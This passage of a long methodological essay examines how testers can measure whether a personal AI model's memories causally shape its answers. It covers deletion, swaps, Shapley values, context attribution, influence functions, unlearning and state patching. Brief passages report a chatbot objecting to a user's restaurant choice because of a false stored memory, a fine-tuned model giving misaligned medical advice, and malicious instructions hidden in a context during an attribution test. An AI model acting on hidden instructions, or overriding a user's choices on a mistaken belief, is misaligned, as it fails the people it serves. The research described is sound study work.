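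The experience version would gain support if people who had given the same answers to a long questionnaire later had different experiences, and records of those experiences predicted how the people came to differ. General self-knowledge recorded beforehand could not explain those differences. The patients in *Who Are You?* offer a hint of this, because they kept describing the people they had been, as a personal model would if nobody updated its record.

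Support for the process version would have to come from answers that change when a person can't access a memory but still has their general self-knowledge. Trait questions such as "Are you patient?" are a poor test of this. "Would you go back to that hotel?" is more promising, because someone who has forgotten the hotel may have no general fact about themselves to answer from. Such results need not persuade someone who thinks that only the match between answers matters, but they would still show which questions a model without the person's memories is most likely to get wrong.

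When the source person has died, the order of events in dated documents is almost the only evidence left. If Parfit's letters from before his first trip to Venice already discussed cameras and film, the trips did not start his love of photography, though they may have given him his subject.

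## Testing whether a memory supplied as text shapes an answer

When a personal model's record is in the prompt or in a searchable store, a tester can change one memory and leave everything else as it was, which is impossible with a person. The tester then asks the question again and compares the answers.

### Four ways to change a memory

Suppose the question is "What did Parfit most enjoy outside philosophy?" The tester first decides which answers count as naming photography and fixes the model version, the wording and the settings. The tester then asks the question many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how often the model names photography. After changing one memory, the tester repeats the trials and the count.

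The simplest change is to delete the memory. If *R* is the full record, *m* the memory, *q* the question and *a* the answer, the deletion effect is

*D*(*m*) = *P*(*a* | *R*, *q*) − *P*(*a* | *R* without *m*, *q*).

A positive effect means that the memory made the answer more likely, and a negative effect means that it made the answer less likely. If the memories are in a searchable store and the software always retrieves the ten closest passages, deleting one of them adds the eleventh to the list, which may itself change the answer. To measure the effect of the deleted passage alone, the tester has to save the original list of ten and remove the passage from that list.

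Editing changes one detail and keeps the rest. The tester might replace "Venice" with "Rome" throughout the letters and ask which city Parfit most liked to photograph. If the model's answer changes to Rome, it depends on which city the letters name, not just on the fact that he travelled with a camera. For comparison, the tester should also edit a detail that ought not to affect the answer, such as the name of his hotel.

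A swap replaces the memory with a similar one from someone else's life. For example, a researcher could replace the Venice letters with another philosopher's letters about watching birds in Scotland, changing the names to fit. If the letters shape the answer, the model should then name birdwatching more often and photography less. Because a swap keeps the record's length and style about the same, a changed answer is more likely to be due to the content than it would be after deletion, which shortens the record. A swap changes what the model receives, whereas the reassignment test that Ahn and colleagues used gave finished predictions to the wrong people.

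The tester can also insert an invented memory, such as a letter in which Parfit describes an enchanting week in Rome. This is especially useful for a famous person, because the base model cannot have learned in training about a trip that never happened. Nothing else in the record describes the trip, so no other entry can produce the same answer. If the invented memory shapes the answer, this shows that the model can use a memory of this kind, but not that it used the real ones. The tester should work on a copy of the record, because the system may otherwise later describe the trip to Parfit's friends as if it had happened.

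All four tests need a comparison in which nothing changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces the failures of AI agents to particular steps, includes a "null intervention" that resamples the model's decision without changing anything else. For a personal model, the tester can ask the unaltered version the same questions twice and see how much its answers differ by chance.

### When two memories support the same answer

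Suppose Parfit's record contains his letters from Venice and a diary he kept in his darkroom, and that the model names photography with these probabilities:

| What the record contains | Probability of naming photography |
|---|---|
| Letters and diary | 0.80 |
| Letters only | 0.78 |
| Diary only | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting the letters lowers the probability by 0.02, from 0.80 to 0.78, and deleting the diary lowers it by the same amount. A tester who deleted one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much, although deleting both lowers the probability by 0.50.

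The tester would probably not detect the 0.02 effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities and the tester collects *n* answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]. With 200 answers per condition, this is about 0.04, twice the size of the effect. The tester would need about 6,500 answers per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The effect of deleting both is more than ten standard errors from zero with 200 answers per condition.

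Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. They divide a joint result among its contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be added. If the tester starts with neither memory and adds the letters first, the probability rises by 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48. If the diary is already there, adding the letters raises it by only 0.02. The average is 0.25, and the same calculation gives the diary 0.25, so the two shares add up to the full rise of 0.50.

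*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which three AI agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so a deletion test gives all three zero credit. Shapley values divide the 14 points equally, giving each agent about 4.67. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that deletion tests fail in a similar way when a prompt contains repeated passages.

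But a Shapley value can hide how the memories work together. Suppose the letters said only that Parfit was happiest in Venice, and the diary said only that he spent his time there taking pictures. The model might then name photography with probability 0.80 when given both memories and 0.30 otherwise. Each Shapley value would again be 0.25, although deleting either memory would now lower the probability by 0.50. A tester should therefore also report the probability for each combination of memories. If Parfit's family wanted to know what would happen if they withdrew the letters, the tester should give them the deletion effect.

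The number of possible combinations doubles with each added memory. Ten memories have 1,024 combinations, and collecting 200 answers for each would take more than 200,000 answers to one question, so researchers usually test only some combinations. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) draws random subsets of the rules in an agent's memory, has the agent attempt a problem with each subset, and estimates every rule's Shapley value from the successes and failures. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies agents that manage investments, estimates the effects of four factors from eight carefully chosen combinations instead of all sixteen. This halves the work, but each factor's estimate also includes the joint effect of the other three, so it is reliable only if that joint effect is negligible.

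### Finding the influential passages in a long record

A personal record can contain thousands of sentences, and the tester may not know which to delete. To find them, the tester can use context attribution, which scores each part of a prompt by its influence on an answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish two senses in which a passage can be the source of a model's statement. Corroborative attribution finds passages that support the statement, while contributive attribution finds passages that caused the model to make it. A line in Parfit's diary about his love of photography supports the answer "photography" even if the model would have given that answer without it. If the model gave a wrong answer because it misread a letter, the letter caused the answer but does not support it.

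Their method, ContextCite, looks for causes. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely.
3. For each subset, calculate the probability *p* that the model would produce its original answer with only those sentences in the prompt.
4. Convert each probability to its logit, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which has no upper or lower limit.
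5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.

The remaining weights are the scores. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would take 98 runs. In tests on two small open models, the scores predicted the effect of removing text better than several alternatives did. One alternative used the models' attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others. It worked almost as well on one model but badly on the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of insertion test, in which they hid malicious instructions in the context. When the instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

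ContextCite adds up the separate effects of passages, so it can misdescribe memories that overlap. Fitting a linear model to the logits of the four Parfit probabilities, without LASSO's penalty, gives the letters and the diary equal positive weights, which is better than finding no effect. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.87 with both memories and 0.68 with one, when the true figures are 0.80 and 0.78, so a tester who relied on it would expect deleting the letters to lower the probability much more than it does. It is safer to use ContextCite's scores to choose which passages to test, then delete those passages separately and together.

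Newer methods are faster or more exact. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletion results to learn which parts of a model's attention predict the effect of removing a source. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the effect of deleting each source with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy that earlier shortcuts lacked, and tests the method on a model with about a billion weights. But even a perfect estimate of single deletions would give the Venice letters only 0.02.

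Famous people present another difficulty because the base model may already contain the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a deletion method to separate the influence of the supplied text from that of the model's existing knowledge. It measures how much removing each segment lowers the answer's log probability, keeps only the positive effects and converts them into shares of their total. A segment counts as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of segments. The method attributes smaller shares to the model's existing knowledge. But if any effect is positive, at least one segment must reach 1/*k*, however small the effects are. If the probability of a model naming photography were 0.950 with Parfit's record and 0.949 without it, this rule could still credit a diary entry. A simpler test is to ask the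 question with an empty record and report the answer's probability.

A memory's effect is harder to measure from only the logs of a system in use. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if the software always fetches the same number of memories, the results cannot determine how much each one contributed. Suppose every answer draws on exactly five memories, and their contributions simply add up. Raising the value of every memory by one point and lowering the starting score by five would predict exactly the same results. Memories that are often fetched together can also receive credit for one another's effects. The tester can avoid this by varying how many memories the model receives.

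### Experiments on AI agents' memories

Several recent experiments have altered the written memories of AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions and keep notes. Because these agents do not model real people, the experiments can show how strongly written memories affect a model's behaviour, but not whether a model of a particular person uses them as that person would.

The clearest result comes from Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*. They put agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no task. The agents kept text files of what they did and learned, and every hour the researchers reset everything except those files. The researchers later gave each agent four goals, one at a time, such as building as many five-block towers as possible in an hour.

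The island had 12 blocks, enough for two such towers, but throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. One agent had discovered this and built six towers on average. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its files, it built two, the most the original blocks allowed. Its scores on the other three goals did not change. The researchers ran each version only five times per goal, so they could have missed a modest side effect, but the drop in towers is hard to explain except by the erasure. They had to erase every mention because a single remaining note might have been enough to preserve the skill.

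Deletion can also improve performance. Another agent's notes included the false claim that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent built taller towers after this claim was deleted. A third agent had learned to throw blocks while jumping. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point, but it did better at getting as many objects as possible up there. A memory that helps with one question can therefore hurt with another.

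*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons of this kind to decide whether a chatbot should keep a memory. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague, and the system wrongly records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, it objects when the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday dinner. To catch such mistakes, ConMem writes three new questions for each memory: one that the memory should help with, one that it should not affect, and one that changes the circumstances so that using the memory would be risky. The system answers each question with and without the memory. One AI judge then picks the better answer without being told which one used the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

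ConMem agreed with users' own decisions about what to store in 75.16 percent of 1,079 cases, only slightly better than the 72.2 percent that storing everything would have achieved. When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge that checks whether the memory caused the difference in quality between two answers, accuracy fell to 55.05 percent. Apparently, the answers often differed for other reasons. The conversations behind the memories were synthetic, but the three kinds of question would suit a personal model too. For example, the Venice letters should affect the answer to a question about photography but not the answer to one about arithmetic.

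In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent notices that a memory no longer applies. They trained a small model to compare the situation in which it had formed a memory with the current one, then keep, rewrite or reject the memory. For 1,000 test cases, another model minimally edited the current situation so that the memory no longer applied. The rejection rate rose from 0.6 to 6.4 percent in a text-based household simulation and from 72.1 to 78.8 percent in a simulated online shop.

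Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent responds to fine details, which it does, though not very strongly. In the household simulation, the agent passed on 46.0 percent of the memories unchanged before the edit and 37.3 percent after it. If the edits really made the memories inapplicable, the agent missed the problem in more than a third of cases.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, also keep the memory fixed and change the question, for example by asking a system with memories of driving in the United States about driving in Britain. They measure how the model's internal activity shifts before it answers, and report that these shifts reveal misapplied memories that often can't be detected from the answers alone. The method requires access to that internal activity. Also, an internal shift that never changes an answer would not count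 as causal dependence, which concerns the answers.

The largest swap so far is in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). Fifty agents talked to one another on simulated social media. Each had a persona, which was a fixed description of an invented person, and a memory it wrote itself. In one run the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then copied the agents and swapped either the memories or the personas between the authoritarian agent and twenty others. On a set of personality tests, both kinds of swap moved an agent about 60 percent of the way towards the one whose memory or persona it received. Memories moved it slightly farther.

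The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, which suggests that memory and persona overlap, much as the letters and the darkroom diary do. This overlap is unsurprising because an agent with an authoritarian persona writes authoritarian memories. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that all twenty pairs shared the same authoritarian agent, so the 60 percent figure may not hold for milder characters. The same overlap can confound a swap test of a personal model, because someone else's letters also contain that person's tone and opinions, which may affect the answer more than the events do.

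### Concrete memories and trait descriptions

*Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used interviews that an AI moderator had conducted with 188 people for user research, which companies do to learn how people use products. A language model wrote two short descriptions of each participant from the earlier part of their interview. The concrete memory kept facts about the person, while the trait memory left out all objects, places, events and numbers. Another model then used one description or the other to predict the participants' 1,768 replies to later questions.

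An AI judge graded each prediction from 0, for an answer that was off topic or contradicted the real one, to 3, for one that matched it in content and detail. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the concrete memories averaged 0.2636 and the trait memories 0.2477. The difference of 0.0158 (calculated before rounding) has a 95 percent interval from 0.0044 to 0.0271, so it is probably real. But it is small, equivalent to raising one prediction in 21 by a single grade. Both averages are below the score for a prediction that goes in broadly the right direction but gets the core content wrong or leaves it out.

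The concrete memories were also longer, averaging 112 words against 95. The difference persisted in pairs whose lengths were within 15 words of each other, but was no longer clear when Qin and colleagues narrowed the limit to ten, so length remains a possible explanation.

The participants' own words did better than either description. They beat the concrete memory by 0.0253, although they were about three times as long. Generating three answers from the concrete memory and merging them lowered the score by 0.0123 instead of making up the difference.

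To remove the advantage of length, Qin and colleagues tested 500 other people, choosing the sentences of each person's own that best matched the words of the question, up to the length of the concrete memory. These sentences still did better than the concrete memory, by 0.0127. But keeping the most recent sentences worked about as well, so the advantage may have come from which facts were kept rather than from the person's wording.

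These results modestly support the experience version of the causal criterion, because particular facts about a person seem to contain useful information that a list of traits leaves out. They do not show which experience affected which answer, since the researchers replaced the whole description at once.

### What else an edit changes

Editing one sentence of a record can change what the model infers about everything the record leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this with prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. For each of 40 products, they told a model that a shopper had seen the product at a certain price, varied that price from zero to twice the normal level, and asked whether the shopper would buy it. As prices rose, the model's simulated purchases rose at first and then fell, whereas about 1,000 real people who answered similar questions bought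 less, as expected.

Gui and Toubia found a likely reason by asking the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the stated price was higher, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time, that a rival product cost more and that the product would keep longer. Zhang and Ma described the same problem, using a person's age as the example.

The underlying problem is that the prompt is ambiguous. "The price is $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price at $8, or that the shopper happens to be in a shop that charges $8. The two readings have different right answers, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. An edited record has the same ambiguity. "Parfit went to Rome every year" could describe the same man with a different destination, or a different sort of man, perhaps one with a religious interest in the city.

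Some of these extra changes may be legitimate. Yearly trips to Rome might have given Parfit Italian friends and a liking for ruins, and if the tester wants to know the effect of the experience, those consequences are part of that effect. The trips could not have altered his childhood or his eyesight, so the tester can borrow Gui and Toubia's method and ask the model about such facts before and after the edit. If the answers shift, the edit has changed more than the trips and their consequences.

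Adding sentences to hold the other facts fixed may not help. When Gui and Toubia told the model the price of a rival cola, its simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Mentioning the rival's price had made it decisive, which it is not for real shoppers. Similarly, a note that Parfit's religious views were the same as before might lead the model to answer a question about photography by discussing churches.

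When Gui and Toubia told the model that the price had been chosen at random, and from what range, errors fell in every model they tried, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. This method is less suitable for testing a personal model. If the tester explains that someone has replaced "Venice" with "Rome", the model may infer what a careful reader should conclude from the change, instead of using the record as it would when a family member asks a question. A swap or an invented letter that fits the rest of the record needs no explanation, though the model can still draw unwanted inferences from it.

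### From dependence to resemblance

Even a clean result shows only that the model's answer causally depends on the supplied memory. Causal resemblance is harder to show, because for most memories nobody knows how the experience affected the person. It can be easier to show that a model lacks causal resemblance, because some changes to a record could not have mattered to the person. Suppose the tester moves the Venice letters from the middle of the prompt to the end, without changing a word, and the probability of naming photography rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Parfit's love of photography cannot have depended on where his letters would appear in a prompt, so at least part of their influence on the model must come from something that had no counterpart in his life.

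## Testing memories learned in training

After a builder has fine-tuned a model on Parfit's letters and diaries, deleting the Venice letters from the record no longer changes the model's answers. To find out how those letters affected its answers, a tester has to train another model without them or estimate how such a model would answer.

### Training with and without an experience

Retraining is the reference test by which researchers judge cheaper methods. It has four steps:

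1. Collect every document about the experience, such as all of Parfit's letters and diary entries about Venice.
2. Train one copy of the model on the full record and another on the record without those documents. Both copies start from the same weights and receive the remaining documents in the same order.
3. Repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the documents.
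4. Ask both copies in each pair the same question and average the differences between their answers.

Let *R* be the full record, *M* the documents about the experience, and *P*ₛ(*a* | *q*; *R*) the probability that a model trained on *R* with seed *s* gives answer *a* to question *q*. Over *S* seeds, the effect of the documents is

*E*(*M*) = (1/*S*) Σₛ [*P*ₛ(*a* | *q*; *R*) − *P*ₛ(*a* | *q*; *R* without *M*)].

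A tester can also rewrite the documents before retraining, for example by changing every "Venice" to "Rome". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples in ordinary fine-tuning data.

Several seeds are necessary because training twice on the same documents gives two different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each training run as one draw from a range of possible models. In one of their small examples, removing one data point changed the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. Suppose every model trained with the Venice letters names photography with probability 0.70, while half of those trained without them give 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The average effect is zero even though removing the letters changed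 every model's probability by 0.25, so the tester should report the spread as well as the average.

A tester needs far fewer copies if they are matched. If removing the letters lowers the probability by 0.05, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the tester needs about 63 unmatched copies of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. About nine matched pairs are enough if their results correlate at 0.9.

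Testing many memories still takes a lot of computation. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. They removed 50 passages one at a time from a set of 1,024 and used 50 seeds, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, including those on the full set. Each run takes less computation for a personal model, because the tester retrains only the person's adapter. Nine pairs for one experience would take 18 short runs, but testing 1,000 diary entries separately with nine seeds would take 9,009.

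It may be faster to make the copies from a prompt. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) train a model to give the same output probabilities without a prompt as it gave with one, often in about five minutes. A tester could do this twice with Parfit's record, once including the letters and once leaving them out. The researchers tried the method with instructions, worked examples and news headlines, which are much shorter than a life's correspondence.

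Both copies share whatever the base model already contained about Parfit, so the comparison measures only what fine-tuning on the letters added, no matter how the tester makes the copies.

### The same fact in many documents

Removing the Venice letters may change little if Parfit also described the trips in his diary. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two aims that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the effect of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes everything the model learned about a subject from any example. In their illustration, a model has learned to recognise shapes. If someone untrains two circles and a star, the model still recognises circles, because its training data contained many others, but it no longer recognises the star.

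Untraining the letters would show only what the letters contributed to the answer. A tester who wants to know whether the answer depends on Parfit's experience needs to make the model unlearn the trips, which would show what the whole written record of them contributed. This requires finding every document that mentions the trips, even indirectly.

A model can still answer correctly after a thorough search has removed the sentences that support a fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on Wikipedia, then retrained them without the sentences that supported certain facts. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they would cut every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. They also cut sentences that mentioned only one of a fact's two names, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts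 with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The search may have missed some forms of the names, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

Some answers also improved. With "Warsaw" removed, the model could correctly answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic, which the full model had got wrong. Removing Venice from Parfit's record could likewise correct an answer about St Petersburg. That would show that the letters affected the answer, but not that they had taught the model anything about St Petersburg.

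### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document from the trained model alone. For a training document *z* and a question-and-answer pair *q*, the influence is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*, *θ*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).

- *θ*\* is the list of the model's weights at the end of training.
- *L*(*z*, *θ*\*) is the loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts its text. *L*(*q*, *θ*\*) is the loss on the answer, −log *P*(answer | question).
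- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all *n* training documents. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

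The formula follows from how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly less. At the end of ideal training, the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Reducing the document's share of the average loss by a small amount *ε* moves the minimum by about *εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the answer's loss gives the change in that loss. Removing the document corresponds to *ε* = 1/*n*, so the predicted change is *I*/*n*.

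Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is 3 for the answer and 2 for the document, and *H* is 4. The influence is then 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. With 100 training documents, removing this one should raise the loss on the answer by 0.015, which would lower the answer's probability from 0.80 to about 0.788.

The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for real networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that practical calculations can estimate how the model would respond to a correction that kept it close to its present state, rather than the effect of retraining. The Hessian for an adapter with a million weights would also have a trillion entries, far too many to compute, so researchers use approximations.

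*f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores also vary considerably when the training data is merely shuffled. They can miss the joint effect of a group of documents, as deletion tests do when two memories support the same answer. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), they also cannot separate the effects of a model's original training from those of fine-tuning, which is a particular problem if the source person is famous.

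When Li, Le and colleagues compared the scores with their 2,550 training runs, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects averaged 0.36 for an established method and 0.40 for their own. These correlations are too low to establish what any one document did. The scores were more useful for choosing groups of documents. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of training passages that their method ranked most helpful for predicting a given text, and the retrained model predicted that text much worse. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% made it predict the text slightly better. A tester can therefore use influence scores to decide which documents to remove, then retrain the model without them to measure the effect.

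### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers have also checked whether the documents with the highest scores state the facts in a model's answers. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) trained a model on invented facts so that the true sources would be known. Later studies traced real facts through much larger collections and often found that the most influential documents did not state them.

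*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a model that correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage ranked second was a comment thanking someone for posting the song "Addis Ababa Bete" by a different Alemayehu, and a reader could not infer Shumye's place of death from it. The model also correctly answered that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch. The top passage didn't mention his language, but a reader could infer it from the passage's account of his birth in Amsterdam and his ancestry in the Netherlands.

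For each question, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) searched the 500 most influential of five million documents for the answer. It found the answer for 55 percent of factual questions when the model had seven billion weights, but for only 30 percent when the model had 35 billion.

The newest study, by Sindlinger and colleagues, has an advantage because retraining had already identified relevant sentences. They analysed only facts that a model learned from the full data but did not learn without those sentences. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19 percent mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned only one. This result is partly an artefact, because their scoring gave extra weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They also trained each model with only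 one seed.

Sentences with only one name may still influence the model's answers. Frequent mentions of Paris, for example, could make "Paris" a likelier answer to any question about a French city. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a related study of grammar, in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that did not contain the construction they were testing. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so indirect evidence evidently can matter.

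A hotel bill headed "Venice" could make a model of Parfit more likely to name Venice as his favourite city to photograph. The answer would then depend causally on a document from his trip, but the bill would have influenced the model simply by repeating a word, which is not how the trip influenced him.

Influence scores are least reliable for facts that a record mentions often. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning the same value. They measured recall, the share of the true source documents that a method ranked at the top. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from one to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for one well-known method, EK-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for another, TRAK. A simple keyword search did well throughout, helped by the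 functions' unusual names.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it may convey the fact. They also give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a word, the standard gradient is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. At *p* = 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Using log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

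Yu and colleagues then tried the log-odds correction on real facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. For TRAK, the correction increased the largest drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent, so the documents it ranked highest mattered more. This is encouraging for personal models, since a man's papers would repeatedly mention a fact like his love of photography.

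### Copying internal states

Retraining can show that an experience affects an answer, but not how. To study how, researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Suppose a model of Parfit says he would wait for fog to photograph Venice and for sunshine to photograph Rome. The tester asks about Venice and saves the numbers that one layer of the network computes while processing the city's name. The tester then asks about Rome, but replaces that layer's numbers for "Rome" with the saved ones. If the answer changes to fog, the saved numbers carry information that decides between the two answers. If the answer is still sunshine, the information may travel by another path, or by several at once.

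This could expose some of the ways of reaching an answer that seem not to count. If a model answers as if Parfit were a typical tourist, a tester might find an internal state of the model that differs between tourists and other people. Replacing that state should then change the answer about photography, even though every fact about Venice stays the same.

Copying a state, however, overwrites everything the network had gathered at that point, so the tester cannot tell whether a component retrieved a fact or only passed it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping weights. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about films and actors, then used the fine-tuned weights for some words of a question and the original weights for the rest.

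The model could retrieve a new fact either while reading the actor's name or at the last word before it answered. Using the fine-tuned weights at only these two places almost restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else left performance near zero. A similar test could show whether a model of Parfit brings in his photography as soon as it reads "Venice" or only when it is about to answer.

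Habits and skills may depend on different mechanisms in a model. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each word and uses them when it writes. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied these numbers between fine-tuned models and their base models for 12 trained behaviours. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, but skills such as parsing sentences into a formal structure did not. One model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. Its base model gave no such answers by itself, but gave them 4.8 percent of the time with the copied numbers. A personal model's manner might therefore depend mainly on how it reads a question, but none of the 12 behaviours involved facts about someone's life.

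None of these methods identifies the document that a state came from. To do that, a tester would have to combine them with retraining, for example by copying states between two models of Parfit that differ only in whether they were trained on the Venice letters.

### Comparing the route with the person's own

The process version of the causal criterion requires the process by which the model reaches its answers to match the person's. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. The tester writes down a proposed process as a small algorithm with separate steps, then looks for a map from the network's states to those steps. The algorithm is a correct description if changing a state in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Researchers usually score the match by copying a state and measuring how often the network then gives the answer the algorithm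 predicts.

The result depends on how the tester describes the person. A tester might say that Parfit recalled a foggy morning, noticed that he had enjoyed it, and answered "fog", or just that he knew he preferred fog and said so. A model that goes straight from a stored preference to the answer matches only the shorter description, yet both could be true of him at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. At the most detailed level, every network is trivially an interpretation of itself.

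A match can also be too easy to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be of any complexity. They obtained a perfect score with language models whose weights were still random, on a task those models could not do. Most researchers prevent this by allowing only linear maps, but networks may store some information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a real match.

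A tester can reduce these problems by choosing the description and the type of map in advance, and by running the same test on an untrained network. The results still apply only to the model, because nobody can copy a state into a person's head to check whether the description is true of that person.

### Removal of learned information as an ablation

Methods for making a model forget could, in principle, replace retraining, but many of them change the model's outputs without undoing what it learned. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that the term should apply only when the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many methods instead train the model to refuse, make its answers less certain or replace one answer with another.

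Those methods would give badly misleading results if used as ablations. Suppose a model of Parfit names photography with probability 0.80, and a model retrained without the Venice letters does so with probability 0.70, so the letters' effect is 0.10. If the tester instead trains the original model to avoid Venice, the model might also start to avoid photography, and the probability could fall to 0.05. The tester would then report an effect of 0.75.

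The opposite error is also possible, because a model may stop mentioning Venice while what it learned from the letters still shapes its other answers. Yoon, Jun and No cite studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back after a paraphrased question, a little more fine-tuning, or quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory.

Removal is more promising when researchers check it against retraining. A tester could retrain the model without a few memories, confirm that the removal method produces a model that gives the same answers, and then use the method on the rest. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) similarly used unlearning to estimate the influence of whole datasets, though not of single documents, and reports more accurate results than earlier methods.

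Builders could also design a model to make removal easy. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes networks with a shared part and many small groups of neurons called sinks, only a few of which are active at a time. During training, information specific to one source tends to collect in that source's sinks, and switching them off removes it without retraining. The design handled about six million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. A builder could treat all of Parfit's documents about Venice as one source and switch off its sinks to see what changes. But information that several sources share collects in the shared part, so his love of photography might survive there even if the letters had helped to teach it.

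No published study seems to have applied any of these tests to a single memory in a model of a real person. Wigbels and colleagues came close by training per-person adapters on browsing histories, but they compared whole records. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows general traits such as humour through a model's training, not anyone's particular experiences. A first test could be small. Researchers could repeat the before-and-after comparison with a traveller, but instead of adding the travel diary to a prompt, they could train nine pairs of adapters, with the diary included in the training data for only one adapter in each pair.

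## What an outside audit would need

A hospital, a court or a grieving family that relies on a personal model usually can't run the tests in the last two sections, because only the builder can change the record or retrain the model. Builders can more easily hand over other evidence, such as a log of the memories the system looked up, the citations in its answers, or the model's own explanations. All of these can mislead, even though they look like evidence of what caused an answer.

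### Retrieval logs

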